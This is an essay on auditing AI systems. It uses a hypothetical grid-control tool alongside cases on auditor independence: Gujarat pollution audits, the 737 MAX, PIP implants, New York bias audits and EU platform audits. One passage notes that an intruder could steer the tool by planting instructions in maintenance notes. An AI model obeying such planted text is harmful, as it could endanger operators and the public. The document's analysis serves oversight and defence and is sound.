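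Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes the evaluators' access better than their authority, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR's employees need Anthropic's continued agreement to stay. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

### When a conclusion expires

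Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered. Such delays are hard to avoid. If the grid vendor releases a new version every six weeks and an audit takes two months, the auditor will always report on a version that the vendor has already replaced.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions on which it depends, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would combine three kinds of checking:

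- Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture.
- A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a further review.
- Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's answers and its settings.

EU law mainly ties reassessment to events. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count.

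The provider is usually the first to decide whether a change is substantial. The grid vendor also assesses its own system, so it would decide whether its update requires a new assessment and then carry that assessment out. It might write in its documentation that it will adopt each new model the developer releases, and argue that it had therefore planned every update. An authority could reject such an open-ended plan, but only after finding out about it. A notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for systems listed in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products, whereas a self-assessment has no expiry date.

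Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

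For a stroke detector, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the updated version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. Keeping the same minimum would stop small losses from adding up over several versions. An energy regulator could approve a similar plan for the grid tool if the developer announced new models early enough for the vendor to run the promised tests.

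Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes. Suppose the vendor sends the same 150 recorded disturbances through the live system every night and compares the recommendations with the previous night's. If a silent update alters 2% of recommendations, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 150 will change. If the update alters only one in 10,000, the chance is about 1.5%, and repeating the same 150 inputs the next night won't improve it. Some language models vary their answers without any update, so the vendor first has to measure how much variation is normal.

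Safeguards need monitoring too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. The company then raised its estimate of that risk. A gap of that length could begin and end between two yearly audits.

### Three changes to the grid tool

Suppose auditors have examined the developer, tested the vendor's finished tool and run drills in the control room, all with good results. Three things change during the following year.

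| Change | What it invalidates | What remains useful | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model version | Replay results and error rates | The audit of the developer's practices, and much of the operator's | The developer, and the vendor if somebody tells it |
| The vendor connects the tool to maintenance records | Tests of the finished system and its security | Tests of the model alone | The vendor |
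| The operator has one engineer approve recommendations at night instead of two | The results of the night-time drills | Tests of the model and the system | Only the operator |

After a model update, no one should rely on the earlier test results until the vendor has compared the two versions. The vendor can run both on the same 500 disturbances. If the results differ on 12, engineers need to examine only those 12 cases. If the results never differ, the vendor can be 95% confident that the versions would differ in fewer than 0.6% of similar disturbances. If the vendor planned for updates and the new version stays within the limits the vendor set, EU law would probably not require a new assessment.

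**The new connection** is easier to overlook. The vendor wants the tool to read repair crews' notes so it can avoid circuits where people are working. Suppose someone writes "do not disconnect" beside a circuit during a generator test and forgets to delete the note. Months later the tool still skips that circuit, and the operator sheds too little load. The old replays would not reveal the problem because they contain no notes.

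The connection should void the earlier system tests, including the security tests, because an intruder could now try to steer the tool by planting instructions in a note. The connection is probably a substantial modification if the vendor did not plan for it in the original assessment. But if the operator's own IT staff set it up, the vendor might not know it exists.

**The change in staffing** doesn't alter the software, so the EU rule on modifications doesn't apply. If two engineers stopped three out of four planted mistakes in the drills and one engineer stops half, twice as many wrong disconnections will go ahead. The developer and the vendor would have no reason to suspect a problem, and the energy regulator would find out only if it asked.

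The manager who sets the shift rota may never have seen the audit report. To help with this, the auditor can list the number of engineers among the conditions the conclusion depends on, and the operator can require new drills before anyone changes that number.

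## Who pays the auditor, and what follows a bad audit

Suppose an auditor discovers that a lone engineer on the night shift misses half of the planted mistakes. The auditor has to report this to the grid operator, which pays for the audit and wants to save money on night shifts. If the operator can hire somebody else next year, or keep the report in a drawer, the auditor has a reason to phrase the finding gently. An auditor's independence depends on three things:

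- money, meaning whether the auditor's income depends on the company it examines;
- choice, meaning who appoints the auditor and who can dismiss it;
- publication, meaning who decides what regulators and the public can read.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier hired by the grid vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
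| METR's staff inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, within legal limits |
| Audit under the EU's Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The platform, but the European Commission gets the full report |
| Pollution audits in the Gujarat trial | A central pool | Researchers, at random | The auditor files the report with the regulator |

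An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, for example, but could refuse it access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put their access at risk. They also think banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

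### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

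The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
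3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also arranged back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

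The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants raised the old system's average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate by almost half, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

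The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Plants slightly above it risked little if auditors reported their emissions honestly.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the study had no separate control group for the bonus. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no report in the first year, so the new system did nothing about plants that avoided audits. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

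In March 2015, Gujarat introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment. The government can bar an auditor who falsifies data, permanently if necessary. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can use that clause for compulsory audits, they will again be choosing their own auditors.

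### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. The remedies used in Gujarat are harder to apply to AI audits, particularly audits of frontier developers.

Random assignment requires several available auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but a country might have only three qualified auditors of frontier AI. If one used to advise the developer and another is busy, only one is left to choose. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems, so yearly reassignment would waste much of its work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

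Back-checks also put less pressure on an auditor with few clients. A Gujarat team could audit 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, the team has a 96% chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor with two clients has a 36% chance. To put the same pressure on that auditor, an overseer would need to repeat a much larger share of its work.

A deeper problem with paying auditors for accuracy is that some of their findings are hard to measure. Two competent AI auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. If the AI auditors' pay depended on agreeing, both would have a reason to run the best-known benchmark and stay close to the expected answer. An accuracy bonus makes sense only for claims that somebody can check, such as how many wrong disconnections a named version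 recommended in 500 replays. Such claims are easier to check than a factory's emissions, because a second laboratory can run the same version on the same inputs, while smoke varies from day to day.

The trial also depended on a regulator that could act on auditors' findings. Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its own safety plan, but an auditor's honest finding that the plan is weak has no legal consequence. More honest auditing might therefore change developers' behaviour less than it changed the behaviour of Gujarat's worst polluters.

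### Boeing's engineers checked Boeing's plane

US law lets the FAA delegate checks on a new aircraft to a unit inside the manufacturer. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected the engineers in this unit, paid their salaries and managed much of their contact with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's engineers who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

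The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, based on a single sensor.

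Boeing did not send the FAA updated certification documents about this change. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing had a strong reason to present the differences from older 737s as minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

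The unit's engineers were competent, and the FAA kept the power to refuse the plane. But officials can't decide to re-examine a system if they don't know it has changed. The same could happen if an energy regulator relied on a safety team inside the grid vendor, and the vendor sent the regulator test results for an earlier version of the tool.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers in a manufacturer's unit, allowed those engineers to speak to the agency directly, and set fines for managers who interfere with them. Boeing still pays the engineers in its unit. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

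### The certifier that PIP deceived

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to act as its notified body. TÜV audited PIP's quality system and examined its design documents. The documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, as many as 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

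The fraud could have worked even if TÜV had no commercial reason to avoid awkward questions, though it may have had one. A certifier assigned by the state and paid from a pool would have found the same tidy factory if it had announced its visits. Surprise inspections and tests of finished implants would have been more useful than changing who assigned and paid the certifier.

Patients then tried to hold the certifier liable. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of whether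 patients could claim damages to national law.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it held that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether TÜV had been at fault. In France, a commercial court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the country's highest court quashed the appeal court's decision in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

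The Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud became public, too late to influence the certificates in question. The European ruling gives certifiers a reason not to look for warning signs, because their duties grow once they see one. EU medical device law now partly corrects this by requiring surprise audits at least once every five years.

### New York's bias audits

New York City was among the first places to require audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates.

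The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without violating this law.

Early compliance was low or impossible to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide this for themselves, so an employer that gets a bad result has a reason to conclude that its tool was never covered.

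Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits for their paper *Auditing the Audits* and found 116 published by early November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The researchers knew of no central collection kept by the city, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two.

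Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but missing data could hide a lower ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advances 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.74.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency can seek fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it has to find the violations first. It had relied on complaints, and 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among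 the same companies. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of very large online platforms and search engines. The audit covers duties such as handling illegal content, explaining recommendation algorithms and protecting children. The platforms choose their auditors and, as Google (2025) notes in a report on its own audit, pay them. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend corrections and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it won't.

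Large accounting firms did most of the first-round audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X hired FTI Consulting, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

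The auditors found violations. All 19 platforms audited in 2024 except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published reports received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

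These overall opinions make the platforms look more alike than they are, because one failed duty is enough to make the opinion negative. Counted duty by duty, negative findings fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, according to KPMG (2026), which is one of the auditors. Platforms may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. The figures can't show which, because nobody repeated a sample of these audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

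There is some evidence that the auditors weren't applying the same test. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms' auditors checked a rule on labelling influencers' advertisements. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors understood the rule differently and some checked it much more thoroughly than others.

X's experience illustrates the risk of letting companies choose their own auditors. FTI Consulting wrote a relatively critical first report, with negative opinions even on matters that the Commission was already investigating. X hired a different auditor for the second round, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for switching, such as price, but auditors could easily conclude that a critical report might lose them a client.

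In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading users with its blue ticks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before any platform published an audit. The audits therefore did not start the case, though they may have added evidence.

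Neither New York's law nor the DSA covers AI in critical infrastructure, and neither has produced good evidence on whether audits reduce harm. But they suggest that requiring companies to publish audits achieves little if the authority can't recognise a poor one. An energy regulator would have one advantage over New York, because it already knows which companies run the grid. It could require each of them to report which control-room tools they use, so that a company couldn't appear compliant by saying nothing.

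### What each remedy repairs and costs

| Remedy | What it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Choice | The auditor may not know the technology, and a small field offers few alternatives |
| Pooled fees | Money | Somebody has to set the fee, and a low one buys a shallow audit |
| Rotation | Choice, by limiting how long a relationship lasts | Each new auditor has to learn the systems again |
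| Cooling-off periods | Money, in the form of future jobs | Fewer experts are available |
| Direct reporting to the regulator | Publication | Companies may say less, and the regulator has to protect their secrets |
| Licence loss | Money, by making leniency risky | Clients lose their auditor, and the field shrinks |
| Liability | Money, for the same reason | Higher fees, defensive wording and years in court |

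The old system in Gujarat already had two of these remedies, rotation and the threat of losing certification, but false reports were still common. An auditor has little reason to fear a penalty if nobody repeats its measurements. Rotation can even help a company that dislikes a strict auditor, since the company only has to wait for the next one. A single fixed term of, say, four years, without dismissal or renewal, would work better because the auditor would have nothing to gain from pleasing the client. The auditor could also use what it learned about the developer's systems in several audits.

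Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client are difficult to apply to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields use thresholds of 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each. To stay below 10%, it would need at least eleven, which is more than the number of leading developers. Brundage and colleagues list other ways to fund audits, including payment by insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, a regulator-managed fund, or an industry levy. They don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial.

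Cooling-off periods cause the most difficulty where experts are scarcest. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. If 60 out of 300 had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year ban on auditing any developer would exclude a fifth of the field. A ban limited to audits of their former employer would exclude far fewer.

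The loss of an auditor's licence can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its licences to audit listed companies in 2002, after it was convicted over the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Suspending the individuals responsible, or barring the firm from taking new clients, would do less damage.

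Liability works only up to the amount an auditor can pay. If a blackout costs $2 billion and the auditor has $20 million in insurance and assets, it bears at most 1% of the loss. A large accounting firm has more to lose but may respond by promising less in its report. Courts would also have to decide whether the auditor, vendor or operator should have noticed the fault, as they did with PIP's silicone breast implants.

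Having the auditor report directly to the regulator is the cheapest of these remedies, since the report is already written. It would also prevent a company from hiding a bad result or delaying it while negotiating the wording. Britain's Online Safety Act goes further by giving the communications regulator, Ofcom, a say in the choice of assessor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that Ofcom can commission a "skilled person's report" on a platform or let the platform commission one with Ofcom's approval. Ofcom therefore doesn't need its own team for every subject.

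The law firm Cooley warns AI developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. To protect itself, a developer might have its lawyers run a private audit before the official one. This is useful if the developer fixes the problems it finds, but outsiders may never learn how serious they were.

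The Gujarat system looks affordable for grid tools. Suppose 30 vendors each pay $200,000 a year into a pool, for a total of $6 million, and the energy regulator assigns an approved assessor to each tool. Repeating the tests on six tools, at $50,000 each, would cost $300,000, or 5% of the pool. In a small country, the regulator would have to let assessors work across borders. It should start with replays and other measurements that a second laboratory can repeat.

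There are still too few auditors to assign them to frontier developers at random. Until there are more, a public authority could approve each appointment, forbid the developer to dismiss the auditor during a fixed term, and receive the full report at the same time as the developer. Most of this needs legislation, because the conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois still let the developer choose its auditor.

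The authority also needs a deadline for acting on the reports it receives. If an assessor reports that the grid tool might disconnect a hospital, the energy regulator should have to decide in writing within days whether operators can keep using the tool while the vendor looks for the fault.
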